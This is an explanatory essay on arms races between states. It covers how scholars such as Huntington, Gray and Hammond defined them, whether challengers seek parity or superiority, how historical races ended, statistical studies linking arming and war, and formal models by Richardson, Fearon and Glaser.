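# What challengers seek in arms races, and how arms races end

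## What an arms race is and how its goals are described

An arms race is a peacetime contest in which two states or coalitions build up weapons in response to each other. The best-known cases are the battleship rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. Rivals have armed against each other since antiquity, but most scholars date the first true arms races to the nineteenth century, when steam, iron and mass production began to make existing weapons obsolete. Earlier weapons changed slowly. A wooden warship took a few months to build and could serve for most of a century, and a sailing ship of 1850 did not differ much from one of 1650.

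Nobody is sure who first called an arms buildup a race. According to *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016), the phrase reached the House of Commons in March 1894, when the radical MP William Randal Cremer attacked a "mad race of naval expenditures". This early use was a criticism. The metaphor can also mislead, because arming states have no finishing line.

The most influential definition comes from the political scientist Huntington (1958), whose *Arms Races* describes a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Mutual fear can therefore start an arms race that neither side wants. The definition excludes wartime production. It also excludes a single burst of spending, because the increases have to continue, with each side's next step depending on what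 the other has done. Huntington also denied that many powers can run one "general" arms race. He argued that apparent cases are either sets of unconnected build-ups or several two-sided rivalries going on at once.

A build-up alone is not an arms race. Huntington's example is the United States Navy, which grew through the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unconnected with any other power's fleet. When Congress paid for the country's first three first-class battleships in 1890, it insisted on a limited range to avoid accusations of imperialism, according to Moran's reference entry *Arms Race*. *The Domestic Politics of World Power* (2018) analyses roll-call votes in the House of Representatives and finds that support and opposition followed the social and economic divisions that industrialisation had opened, mainly through interests in trade policy. The navy's share of federal spending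 rose from 7 per cent in 1890 to 21 per cent in 1905, and during those years the need to deter Germany from South America became one argument for new ships. A programme that begins as modernisation can turn into rivalry, and the spending figures alone don't show when that happens.

Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, whose framework Mahnken and colleagues recommended to their contributors, instead define an arms race by effort. They call routine upgrading "maintenance" and reserve "arms race" for states that are arming at or near full effort. This definition would exclude a slow, steady rivalry that Huntington would count. Huntington's wider meaning suits an inquiry into goals better, because a state can pursue a target set relative to its rival's strength slowly or at full effort.

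In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Gray (1982) suspected that the concept is mainly metaphor. States that may one day fight each other naturally seek a favourable balance, so an "arms race" might be ordinary defence preparation under an alarming name. Later in the same essay, however, he writes that there is "no question" that a Soviet-American race exists, with the Soviet Union running and the United States only jogging. The objection still has some force against any list of arms races, because whoever draws up the list has to decide where ordinary preparation stops.

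### Challengers, leaders and their targets

The *challenger* is the state that first builds up its forces to change the existing military balance. The *leader* is the state whose position is challenged (Huntington wrote "challenged state"). The balance before the challenge is settled but not necessarily equal. From the middle of the eighteenth century until 1841, the French navy stood at roughly two-thirds of the British. France then suddenly raised its number of seamen almost to the British figure. In the race that followed, France was the challenger and Britain the leader. A race can also begin between equals, when one decides that it needs larger forces.

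*Parity* means rough equality in the kind of force that both sides treat as decisive, and *superiority* means a clear advantage in it. In 1858 France and Britain each had 29 steam-driven ships of the line, the largest warships of the day. This was parity in the type that now mattered, although Britain still had 35 sailing ships of the line to France's 10. An example of superiority is the ratio of 16 British capital ships (the heaviest warships) to 10 German ones, which even Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, had come to accept by about 1912. Such comparisons are simple when both sides own the same kind of weapon. When one side's bombers face the other's fighters, a count shows little about which side is ahead, because somebody has to judge how well one weapon works against the other.

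A *ratio-goal* is a target expressed as a proportion of the rival's strength. Britain's "two-power standard", which the Naval Defence Act of 1889 made formal, called for a navy at least equal to any two others, and the government measured it by counting battleships of the newest type. An *absolute goal* is set without regard to the rival's strength. Britain had one for cruisers and justified the number by the particular needs of its empire. A goal defined by what a force must be able to do is usually called *sufficiency*. In 1956 American policy sought a "sufficiency of airpower", enough to devastate the Soviet Union in an all-out war, without aiming at any particular ratio to Soviet air strength. In the 1960s officials defined sufficiency in nuclear weapons as the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads. According to *The Urge to Compete* (Gray 1974), that yardstick failed because of domestic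 defence politics and competition between the two states.

Huntington's reasoning explains why absolute goals are incompatible with arms races. If both states held absolute goals, each would build to its own figure and stop. Even one such state would prevent a full-scale race, because its rival could add whatever margin it wanted to a fixed number. But a state with close rivals can seldom ignore them safely. Germany's rulers thought that the Army Law of 1893 had given them a force no other power could surpass. They let the army rest, concentrated on a navy, and in 1911 suddenly realised that they were weaker on land than France and Russia combined.

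Races also differ in what the rivals build. In a *quantitative* race they add more of what they already have, as when Germany added 25,000 men to its army in 1880, citing military reforms abroad. In a *qualitative* race they replace old types of weapon with new ones, as when France laid down four ironclads, warships with iron armour, in 1858 while the British Admiralty kept building in wood. Most races involve some of both. Huntington distinguished the two by the main decision a government faces, which is how much to spend on arms in a quantitative race and how soon to switch to the new weapon in a qualitative one.

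### Four kinds of evidence for a goal

These terms are harder to apply than to define, because governments often have good reason to misstate their goals. Historians can look at what a government declares in public, what it plans to build, what it pays for, and what its officials write to one another. In the case of the German naval challenge to Britain after 1898, these four kinds of evidence conflict.

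Governments make public declarations with an audience in mind. Tirpitz feared that Britain might destroy the German fleet before it was strong enough to be safe, and he hoped to prevent this with a diplomatic "peace offensive" about Germany's harmless intentions. Huntington particularly distrusted absolute language. He thought a government that claims to build only what it needs, whatever others have, is more likely to be hiding its desire for superiority, or hiding from itself that it is competing. Yet some declarations are sound evidence of a government's goals. Britain backed its two-power standard with ten battleships over five years, and when France and Russia responded with their own programmes, it ordered more until it met the standard again.

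Building plans are more specific. Germany intended to lay down three battleships a year for twenty years, which would give it sixty by 1918. Britain would then need ninety to keep its margin, and the German planners judged that it could not bear the cost. According to Moran, naval theory at the time held that a fleet had to be at least two-thirds the size of its enemy's to win a defensive battle. An observer would infer a ratio-goal of two-thirds from the plan alone, but sixty ships would meet that ratio only if Britain stopped at ninety, so the plan rested on a guess about the rival. The rival may also refuse to believe a plan. In 1909 the British government suspected Germany of building beyond its announced programme and authorised four extra "contingency" Dreadnoughts, battleships of the new all-big-gun type. Later revelations showed that the suspicion was groundless.

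Budgets help show how far a state's ambitions go, and Germany's suggest a smaller goal than its naval plan did. A German government fell in 1909 because it could not get the Reichstag, the parliament, to pass the tax reforms needed to pay for three Dreadnoughts a year. Spending can also understate the intensity of a race. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while Britain brought in the Dreadnought and opened the most intense phase of the competition.

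Spending data don't show why states arm. Two neighbours may both arm because a new technology has become available, or because each fears a third state. For this reason, as Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou explain in their study of Greece and Turkey, many statisticians stopped counting arms races and began to count "mutual military buildups", periods in which two states arm quickly at the same time for whatever reason. These counts also differ. Some scholars found a Greek-Turkish buildup in the late 1970s that might have been a race, while others found none at any point in the two countries' history, which includes four wars.

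The same pair once came close to war in a way that spending data would largely miss. After the Greek navy beat the Ottoman fleet in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to buy two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships would arrive first, and the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the chief of staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began to explore a preventive war. The First World War intervened, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Spending data might show the ship orders, but the danger of war is clear only from the record of what the two men discussed.

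Private records are the best evidence of motive, but they can also mislead. In January 1907 Eduard Capelle, a senior adviser to Tirpitz, warned against building battleships faster because Germany "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race". The warning is good evidence that the navy's leaders considered how their pace of building would look abroad, and therefore that the pace alone is a poor guide to their ambitions. It does not show how large a fleet they ultimately wanted. Officials also write to win arguments, and, as Gray argued in 1974, the ministers, admirals and manufacturers behind a programme may want different things from it.

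Officials can even misjudge whether they are ahead or behind. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than the German army, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than the French. The two staffs agreed about every other country's forces. A general on either side who asked for parity would therefore have seemed to the other side to be asking for a bigger lead.

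When a government's private records are closed, outsiders tend to rely on their own assumptions about its goals. American negotiators in the 1970s assumed that both superpowers wanted to reduce the burden of defence and agree on a plateau in weaponry. Gray judged this true of the United States but false of the Soviet Union. Gray was equally wary of leaping to the opposite conclusion, that Soviet leaders were deliberately seeking superiority. Because Gray wrote before historians could use the Soviet archives, this is best taken as a warning about method, which applies to any government whose records are closed.

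### How scholars have studied the subject

Research on arms races has alternated between general models and particular cases. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, whose *Arms and Insecurity* was published posthumously in 1960, wrote equations in which each side's arms grow automatically in response to the other's. Huntington compared thirteen historical races. In 1971 Gray gave a broader definition, which allows more than two parties and requires only that they see each other as adversaries, arm rapidly and shape their forces with an eye to one another. His articles of the early 1970s also classified the strategies, outcomes and motives of racing states. Grant Hammond's *Plowshares into Swords* (1993) applied a much stricter test and found only four arms races between 1840 and 1991, alongside three "military competitions", a rearmament race, a space race and ten "panics", or abortive races.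 The Soviet-American nuclear rivalry is not among the four. Gray (1996), reviewing the book in *Arms Races and Other Pathetic Fallacies*, thought Hammond had, if anything, missed some panics, such as the American one of 1950–51.

Statistical studies developed alongside this work, and researchers mostly used them to test whether arming leads to war. Susan Sample, one of the main contributors, found that among major powers arming was associated with war only before 1945. These studies reveal little about what a challenger wanted because, as Nioutsikos and colleagues argue, motives call for qualitative work on particular periods. The 2016 volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues contains a good deal of that work, by historians who have used archives in many countries. Its introduction distinguishes three accounts of what drives a race: technology that governments cannot safely ignore, domestic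 politics and business interests, and each state's reaction to the other. Which account is right affects how a challenger's goals should be described. If domestic interests drive a build-up, the state may not be aiming for any particular ratio of forces, and a coalition may have agreed on the slogan of parity afterwards.

We can ask of any challenger what it wants, what it gets, and why it sometimes gives up. Historians can most easily establish what it gets, because they can count the ships or missiles afterwards, provided that they agree on which ones mattered. To work out what it wants, they have to compare declarations, plans, budgets and private papers. A challenger's giving up is a case of *withdrawal*, in which one side abandons its ratio-goal, openly or tacitly, while the other keeps its own. France withdrew in the mid-1860s, when it stopped seriously contesting Britain's three-to-two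 lead at sea after some twenty-five years of intermittent competition.

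## Huntington's thirteen arms races and the "parity or superiority" rule

Huntington's 1958 essay lists thirteen arms races, from France's long naval contest with Britain to the Soviet-American nuclear race, which was then twelve years old. He concluded that in "nine out of ten races" the challenger's slogan is parity or superiority.

Huntington reasoned from the balance before the race. A weaker state that starts a build-up usually "aspires to parity or better". Where two states are already equal, the race begins when one of them decides that it needs to be stronger. A state that is already ahead could also start a race to widen its lead, but Huntington thought this rare, because the extra security of moving from 2:1 to 3:1 is seldom worth the expense and the political tension. He also thought a race hardly worthwhile for the weaker side unless it reached equality, presumably because a challenger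 that closes only part of the gap has paid for the weapons and alarmed its rival but is still weaker.

Part of the rule is true by definition, so no historical case could contradict that part. If a race between equals starts because one of them wants to be stronger, that state must be seeking superiority. The rule can only be wrong about weaker challengers, which might want to narrow the gap without closing it.

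### The thirteen races and their goals

The dates and forces in this table are Huntington's. The challengers and their goals come from his remarks elsewhere in the essay, and the endings come from the editors of a 1987 reprint.

| Race | Dates | Forces | Challenger | Goal, where Huntington gives one | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | 1840–66 | Naval | France | Near-equality, up from two-thirds | Petered out |
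| France and Germany | 1874–94 | Land | France | Equality | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | 1884–1904 | Naval | Britain in one passage, France and Russia in another | For Britain, the two-power standard | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | 1890–1902 | Naval | Not named | None | Agreement |
| Britain and Germany | 1898–1912 | Naval | Germany | Less than parity at first | Petered out |
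| France and Germany | 1911–14 | Land | Not clear | None | First World War |
| Britain and the United States | 1916–30 | Naval | United States | A balance to match its growth; no ratio | Agreement |
| Japan and the United States | 1916–22 | Naval | Not clear | None | Agreement |
| France and Germany | 1934–39 | Land | Germany | An end to inferiority; no ratio | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | 1934–41 | Land | Germany | An end to inferiority; no ratio | Second World War |
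| Germany and Britain | 1934–39 | Air | Germany | An end to inferiority; no ratio | Second World War |
| United States and Japan | 1934–41 | Naval | Japan | An end to inferiority; no ratio | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1946– | Nuclear | Soviet Union | A balance to match its growth; no ratio | Still running in 1987 |

Huntington gives a definite target for only four of the thirteen races. One of these, the French target of the 1840s, has to be inferred from what France did, because he quotes no French statement of it. Three of the four targets are parity or better. The fourth is Germany's, which after 1898 was at first a fleet well short of Britain's. For Germany and Japan in 1934 he says only that "continued inferiority was incompatible with their national goals", which could mean that they wanted parity or only 80 per cent. Other evidence may well fill some of these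 gaps in Huntington's favour, but his essay has no table of goals that would let a reader check the count.

Huntington's "nine out of ten" is probably a loose way of saying "nearly always". He calls Germany "the most prominent exception", which implies that there were others, but he doesn't name them. If Germany were the only exception, the rule would hold in twelve of the thirteen races, or 92 per cent.

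Huntington also moves between two claims. His figure is about slogans, which are public declarations, while his argument about cost is about what a sensible government would aim for. He links the two through the German case, explaining why Germany's limited fleet failed to achieve its purpose and concluding that a weaker power seldom gains by trying only to reduce its inferiority. One failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. If challengers rarely try for less than parity, there are few cases that test whether doing so works, and a government with different geography or allies might do better than Germany did.

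The 1884 entry is muddled about which side was the challenger. For the twenty years before it, British naval spending stayed mostly between £9.5 million and £10.5 million a year, and French spending between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. Huntington names England as the state that upset this balance. Later he describes Britain as "confronted by the Russo-French challenge", and he counts three occasions on which continental rivals challenged Britain at sea and lost. If Britain was the challenger, it got what it asked for, but it already had a stronger navy than France, and Huntington thought stronger powers almost never became challengers. If France and Russia were the challengers, they failed, and he does not say what they had wanted.

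### Where Huntington expected races to settle

The same essay also makes a less quoted prediction about how races turn out. Huntington called the balance before a race a "static equilibrium", in which each state accepts the existing distribution of power. If the race lasts beyond its opening years, which he thought the most dangerous, regular increases on both sides produce a "dynamic equilibrium", in which both forces keep growing but the ratio between them steadies. He thought this ratio would probably lie somewhere between the old balance and the challenger's goal. Together with the rule about slogans, this means that challengers typically demand parity but end up with less than parity.

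The Anglo-German race ended between the old balance and the challenger's goal. The 16:10 ratio that Tirpitz had accepted by about 1912 gave Germany 63 per cent of Britain's strength in capital ships, far above its minor fleet of the 1890s but well below the parity that had begun to look possible once the Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete. The Anglo-French race fits this pattern less well. France reached rough parity in steam battleships in 1858 and matched or led Britain in ironclads for much of the early 1860s, but by 1866 it had thirteen ironclads to Britain's nineteen, back to about the two-thirds it had started with. Over the whole race French strength lay between the old balance and the goal, but the final result did not.

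Huntington allowed that, over the long haul, one state may gradually achieve most of its objective while the other accepts defeat. This makes his prediction hard to test, because a race that settles in the middle confirms it and a race that settles at either end falls under the exception. A better test would estimate the ratio between the two sides before and after each of the thirteen races, in a type of force that both thought decisive, but Huntington does this for only a few.

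### How the races ended

In February 1987 the Federation of American Scientists, a lobby group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, reprinted Huntington's essay in its newsletter. The editors added judgements on how each race had ended, which they attributed to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. They warned readers that Huntington's article did not make these judgements explicitly.

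Their list shows five races that ended in war and three that ended in arms control. Argentina and Chile ended their race with a treaty in 1902, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the Japanese-American race, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended the Anglo-American one. Four others "petered out", meaning that one or both sides slackened without a formal agreement. A summary box on the same page gives five for this last group, probably because someone included the nuclear race, which had not yet ended, to bring the total to thirteen.

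According to the box, the races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, those that ended in arms control about ten, and those that petered out, twenty. The dates in the list give 5.4, 10.7 and 20 years, but the 20-year figure is right only for the four races in the list. The editors thought the averages gave some support to Huntington's view that the danger of war falls as a race goes on.

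Averages are a poor test of this because war cuts a race short, so races that end in war tend to look brief whatever the cause. A better test is how many of the races still running at a given age ended in war. Three of the thirteen ended in war within five years. Ten lasted longer, and two of those ended in war during the next five years. Seven lasted more than ten years, and none of them ended in war. This supports Huntington, at least on his own list.

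But the result depends heavily on where he ended one race and began the next. France and Germany appear three times. Their first race petered out in 1894, their second led to war in 1914, and their third led to war in 1939. If we treated 1874 to 1914 as a single race, a peaceful ending after twenty years would become a war after forty. Britain and Germany went to war only two years after their naval race had supposedly petered out. Japan and the United States stopped racing under the treaty of 1922, started again in 1934 and were at war by the end of 1941. So three of the seven peaceful endings were followed by a war between the same two states. Huntington's thirteen races involve nine sets of opponents, and in four of them the opponents had fought each other by 1941.

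The five wars are not independent either. Four of them are parts of the Second World War, listed separately because Huntington counted only two-sided races. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* instead treats the great powers' arms programmes of the 1930s as one linked race. If we count that crisis once, the list contains two wars, three agreements and four races that petered out. It also becomes harder to say that racing caused the wars. Many people concluded from the 1930s that France, Britain and the United States had failed to prevent war because they had armed too little, the opposite of the lesson that Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, had drawn from 1914.

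### Which cases make the list

Huntington wrote that people will disagree about what counts as an arms race and when it started, because an arms race is a matter of degree, and he offered his list "at the risk of seeming arbitrary". Mahnken and colleagues find a good deal of consensus about the major historical cases, but think there are too few of them, with too little comparable data on spending and weapons production, to support reliable models.

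Hammond's stricter list shows how much the choice of cases matters. Gray reports in *Arms races and other pathetic fallacies* that three of Hammond's four arms races overlap with Huntington's: the Anglo-German naval race, which Hammond dates from 1902; the Franco-German land race of 1911–14; and a naval race of 1916–22 among Japan, the United States and Britain, which Huntington divides into separate pairs. The fourth, between Japan and Russia from 1895 to 1904, ended in the Russo-Japanese War and is not on Huntington's list. In all, two of Hammond's four races ended directly in war.

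Other entries change under Hammond's test. The Anglo-French contest of 1840–66 becomes three short panics, in 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61, and Argentina and Chile do not appear. Hammond dates the contest between Britain and the Franco-Russian side only from 1894, as a "military competition" that followed panics in 1885–89 and 1892–93. Mahnken and colleagues regard his history as dated and point out that he used only English-language sources, so his list isn't a neutral standard. Still, Huntington and Hammond, two careful scholars with similar material, agree on only a handful of cases.

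The selection of cases also affects the rule that challengers seek parity or superiority. A build-up counts as an arms race only if a rival responds, and a state that wants only a modest improvement may not alarm its rival enough to start one. A case also drops out if the rival attacks early. Huntington mentions that Egypt began to rebuild its forces with Soviet weapons in 1956 and that this helped persuade Israel to attack, but the episode is not among his thirteen races. His list probably over-represents challengers that wanted a great deal and had rivals able to respond. Parity could therefore be the usual slogan in famous races even if most states that build up their forces want less.

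Gray (1971) raised more general doubts in *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, writing that beyond some banal and questionable hypotheses "we really know very little about arms race phenomena". He complained that researchers looked only at states, when groups inside a state can also race. His 1982 essay, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021), criticises theorists for concentrating on what each side builds in answer to the other and neglecting the political quarrel behind it. Some overlap between arms races and wars is therefore to be expected. In *Arms races and other pathetic fallacies* he adds that a government can change its foreign policy in an afternoon but not its defence programme. A new class of ship that looks like a reply to a rival may therefore have been planned for years, and an outsider who inferred the government's goal from the timing would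 be misled.

### Statistical studies of races and war

From the late 1970s, statisticians tried to avoid hand-picked lists by applying one rule to every case. They tested whether disputes between states are more likely to become wars when both sides have been arming quickly. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, fitted curves to each major power's arms spending to estimate how fast it was changing, and built an index of arms racing from the results. Among 99 serious disputes between major powers, war followed in 23 of the 28 that came with an arms race (82 per cent) and in 3 of the 71 that did not (4 per cent).

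These figures suggested that an arms race was almost enough to predict war, but they did not hold up for long. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, criticised both the index and Wallace's coding of disputes. He repeated the test on serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, using data from the Correlates of War Project, an academic database of wars and lesser conflicts. Three of the 13 disputes with an arms race led to war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the 73 without one (12 per cent). With so few cases, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Nine of the twelve wars began without an arms race.

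One argument concerned the world wars, because splitting a war among many states into pairs can let a single crisis supply a large share of the wars in the data. Huntington's list has the same problem. To settle the matter, Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested the link between arming and war using several measures of arms racing and several sets of disputes. It found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

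She found a much weaker link than Wallace did. When she combined Diehl's measure with all militarised disputes between major states, war followed in 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race (26 per cent) and in 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). War was about three times as common in disputes with an arms race, but about three-quarters of those disputes still ended without war. This seems the most reliable of the estimates, though it leaves out arms races that never produced a serious dispute.

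It is also an estimate for great powers. Sample (2002) points out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all earlier statistical work covered only major states, because they had the best data, and that nobody had shown that smaller states behave the same way. She extended the question to disputes involving minor states. Huntington's list has the same bias, since Argentina and Chile are its only pair of lesser powers.

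A correlation of this kind does not show whether or how arms races lead to war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998), a reply to Sample's earlier article, asks whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might itself push states into war, or it might do so only indirectly, such as by making disputes more frequent. If the relationship is spurious, a deep hostility might produce both the weapons and the war, and stopping the arms race would not prevent the war. Crescenzi and Diehl called for clearer theory, more studies that follow the same states over time, and less reliance on military spending.

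Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl took up the third possibility in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), which covers 1816 to 2000. They examined arms races in the context of long-running rivalries, in which two states already regard each other as enemies, and concluded that the link between arms races and war depends on that context. Gray had argued something similar without statistics.

### Why spending growth cannot reveal a goal

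None of these studies tests Huntington's rule about parity, and better data of the same kind would not help. The studies measure how fast spending grows, which does not show where a state means to stop. If a challenger spends half as much as the leader, and its budget grows by 10 per cent a year while the leader's grows by 5 per cent, it will reach 70 per cent of the leader's spending after about seven years and equality after about fifteen. For the first seven years, its spending will be the same whether it wants 70 per cent or parity. If a war, a treaty or a financial crisis intervenes in the sixth year, the spending figures cannot show which goal it had.

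Some races also bring no growth in spending. Britain's naval budget fell in the Dreadnought years, as it had during an earlier race with France. It dropped from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while Britain was replacing its wooden battle fleet with ironclads and retaking the lead. American military budgets fell after 1953 as the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons, because cuts in other forces saved more than the new ones cost. Huntington thought this normal for qualitative races.

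National totals also combine forces that matter to different rivals. Adding Germany's army and navy budgets together hides that Germany challenged Britain and then France and Russia, with different goals. And when two budgets rise together, the totals don't show which country is the challenger. For 1884, that is hard to determine even with the documents.

A proper test of the parity rule would need a different dataset, covering every major build-up, including those that rivals ignored. Each entry would record the ratio of forces at the start, the ratio the government privately sought and the ratio it reached. Historians would have to find each government's private target in archives, one country at a time.

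## How much is enough: models of a challenger's choice

Huntington claimed that an arms race is hardly worthwhile for a weaker state unless it reaches equality. Models that specify what the weapons are for suggest that this claim is too general. A state that wants only to be safe can usually stop well short of parity, and a state that wants better terms from its rival can sometimes do so too. A state that wants to conquer an equal needs superiority.

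### Richardson's equations

The oldest model has no goals in it at all. Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on weather forecasting, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let x stand for one state's arms and y for its rival's. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

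dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks of arms grow. The terms ky and lx are each state's reaction to the other's weapons. The terms −ax and −by, which Richardson called fatigue, represent how the cost of a state's own arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h are grievances, which would make a state arm even if its rival had no weapons. Negative values represent goodwill.

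The race levels off only if ab > kl. Suppose the rival adds one unit of arms. The first state then builds until fatigue cancels the extra alarm, which takes k/a units. The rival responds to each of those with l/b units, so its first unit leads it to add kl/ab more. If ab > kl, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and both stocks level off. If ab < kl, each round is larger and both states build without limit. Richardson thought that unlimited growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

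Suppose, for example, that k and l are 0.5, a and b are 1, the challenger's grievance is 10 and the leader's is 40. The race settles with the challenger at 40 and the leader at 60. An observer would probably infer that the challenger was aiming for two-thirds of the leader's force, although neither state has a target. A runaway race can mislead in the same way. If the leader reacts twice as strongly as the challenger (k = 1 and l = 2), both stocks grow for ever while the challenger drifts towards 71 per cent of the leader's force. This resembles Huntington's "dynamic equilibrium", but neither state intends it.

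Richardson understood this limitation and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tried them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith notes that exponential growth could equally come from a military industry lobbying its own government. Most surveys of later statistical work find little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most rivals from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

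In the model, adding a third state can also make a stable arms race unstable. If three states each have fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, any two of them alone would reach stable levels of arms, but the three together would race without limit.

Mathematicians still extend the equations. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) lets the coefficients change over time and makes hostility depend partly on public opinion, but its states still react without choosing. The economists Brito and Intriligator had already given governments a decision to make in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974), which treats a race as a problem of allocating resources.

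### Building until an attack no longer pays

The political scientist James Fearon wanted a model in which states choose whether to build weapons, weapons accumulate from one period to the next, and either state can attack at any time. In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), he could find no earlier model with all three features. Many theorists had used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. That game has no option to attack. Other models included that option, but their weapons lasted only one period. Fearon's paper was still an unpublished draft when Arlt reviewed the field in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018).

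In the simplest version, two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other did and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender, and the winner gains control of the loser's territory. Each state fears a *breakout*, in which its rival builds one more unit while the state itself builds none, giving the rival enough to win. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient enough, both keep building until neither could win by a breakout, and then they stop.

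Suppose that an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's force. If each side has two units, a state that builds a third has three against two, which is just enough to attack. If each side has three, one more unit gives a state four against three, which is too few, so both stop at three. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, both stop at one unit. If it needs only 1.1 to one, they stop at eleven. In general, if an attacker needs m times the defender's force, both stop at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1), so the race lasts longer when attacking is easier.

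The two states end up equal because they started level and had the same fear, although neither was aiming for parity. Fearon's stopping condition also applies to unequal forces, and there the weaker state can safely lag further behind as the forces grow. When m is 1.5, a state facing three units needs three of its own, a state facing nine needs seven (78 per cent), and a state facing thirty needs 21 (70 per cent). One extra unit matters less in larger forces, so the safe ratio falls towards two-thirds. Naval theorists before 1914 thought this proportion necessary for defence, and the Japanese navy's later demand for 70 per cent of the American fleet rested on a similar calculation.

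A state that has fallen too far behind has no reason to build. If it has four units and its rival has eight, a fifth unit will not save it, because the rival needs only seven and a half to win. In the model, the weaker state saves its money and the rival attacks, though Fearon allows that in practice the weaker state might make concessions instead. When the gap is smaller, such as five units against four, it usually closes. If building is cheap and both states care about the future, the weaker one almost certainly builds and the stronger one almost certainly doesn't, because it expects its rival to catch up.

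In this model, the risk of war between identical states comes from the expected cost of the race, not from the race itself. If the states would have to build for a very long time before either was safe, they may prefer to fight at the start, and this is more likely when the technology favours attackers. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) challenges the view of most scholars that such technology is dangerous. In its formal model, a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

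### A worked example

Under the rule used so far, victory is either certain or impossible. Fearon also analyses a version in which the chance of winning changes gradually with the balance of forces. The numbers below illustrate that version and are not estimates for any real weapon.

Two states each hold half of a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and each state loses 0.15. A state with force a defeats a state with force b with probability a/(a+b). Its expected payoff from attacking is its chance of winning minus 0.15. It already has 0.5, so it gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 65 per cent.

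A challenger that wants only safety has to keep the leader's chance of winning at or below 65 per cent, and so its own at 35 per cent or more. This takes at least 35/65 of the leader's force, or about 54 per cent. A challenger that wants to attack needs 65/35, or about 1.86 times the leader's force. Between these two levels, neither side gains by attacking. Parity lies inside this range and has no special importance.

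The safe level is higher if a lead in numbers counts for more in battle. If the chance of winning is a²/(a²+b²), for example, the safe level rises to about 73 per cent, the square root of the earlier ratio, and an attacker needs only 1.36 times the leader's force. The table shows how both levels change with the cost of war.

| Cost of war to each side | Attack pays above | Safe level | Level needed to attack | Safe level (squares) | Level needed to attack (squares) |
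|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 82% | 1.22 times | 90% | 1.11 times |
| 0.15 | 65% | 54% | 1.86 times | 73% | 1.36 times |
| 0.25 | 75% | 33% | 3 times | 58% | 1.73 times |
| 0.35 | 85% | 18% | 5.67 times | 42% | 2.38 times |

So a state that wants only safety should aim close to parity when war does little damage and small advantages decide it, but it can make do with much less when war is very destructive. Fearon's formula gives the same safe levels. The safe ratio is β^(1/n), where β measures how much a state would gain from conquest, allowing for the losses from fighting, and n measures how much a lead counts. In the example, β is 0.54, and n is 1 when forces are compared by their plain numbers and 2 when they are compared by the squares of those numbers.

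None of these figures allows for surprise. If a leader with 100 ships could add ten before the challenger noticed, the challenger would need 54 per cent of 110, or about 59 ships (81 with squares). Better intelligence about the leader's shipyards would therefore let a challenger stop building sooner.

On these assumptions, Huntington was wrong to think that closing only part of the gap is hardly worthwhile. The leader would profit from attacking a challenger with 40 per cent of its force, but not one with 55 per cent. The assumptions are demanding, though, because both governments have to know the odds and the costs, a single count of weapons has to determine the odds, and both states have to start with equal shares.

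### Security seekers and greedy states

The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes states that arm because they are insecure from *greedy* states, which want more than security. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he explains that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. An insecure state is harder to deal with because of the *security dilemma*, in which weapons one state buys for its own protection frighten another into arming.

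This distinction affects whether a challenger's target makes sense. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect its security and other vital interests. If its situation requires weapons, buying them is the right policy, even if war follows. If it does not, the build-up makes the state less secure, and Glaser argues that these "suboptimal" races are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely. In the worked example, a security-seeking challenger that went on from 54 per cent to parity would spend more without becoming safer. Real governments can't locate the threshold so exactly, and a cautious one would want a margin, but that would justify 65 or 70 per cent rather than parity.

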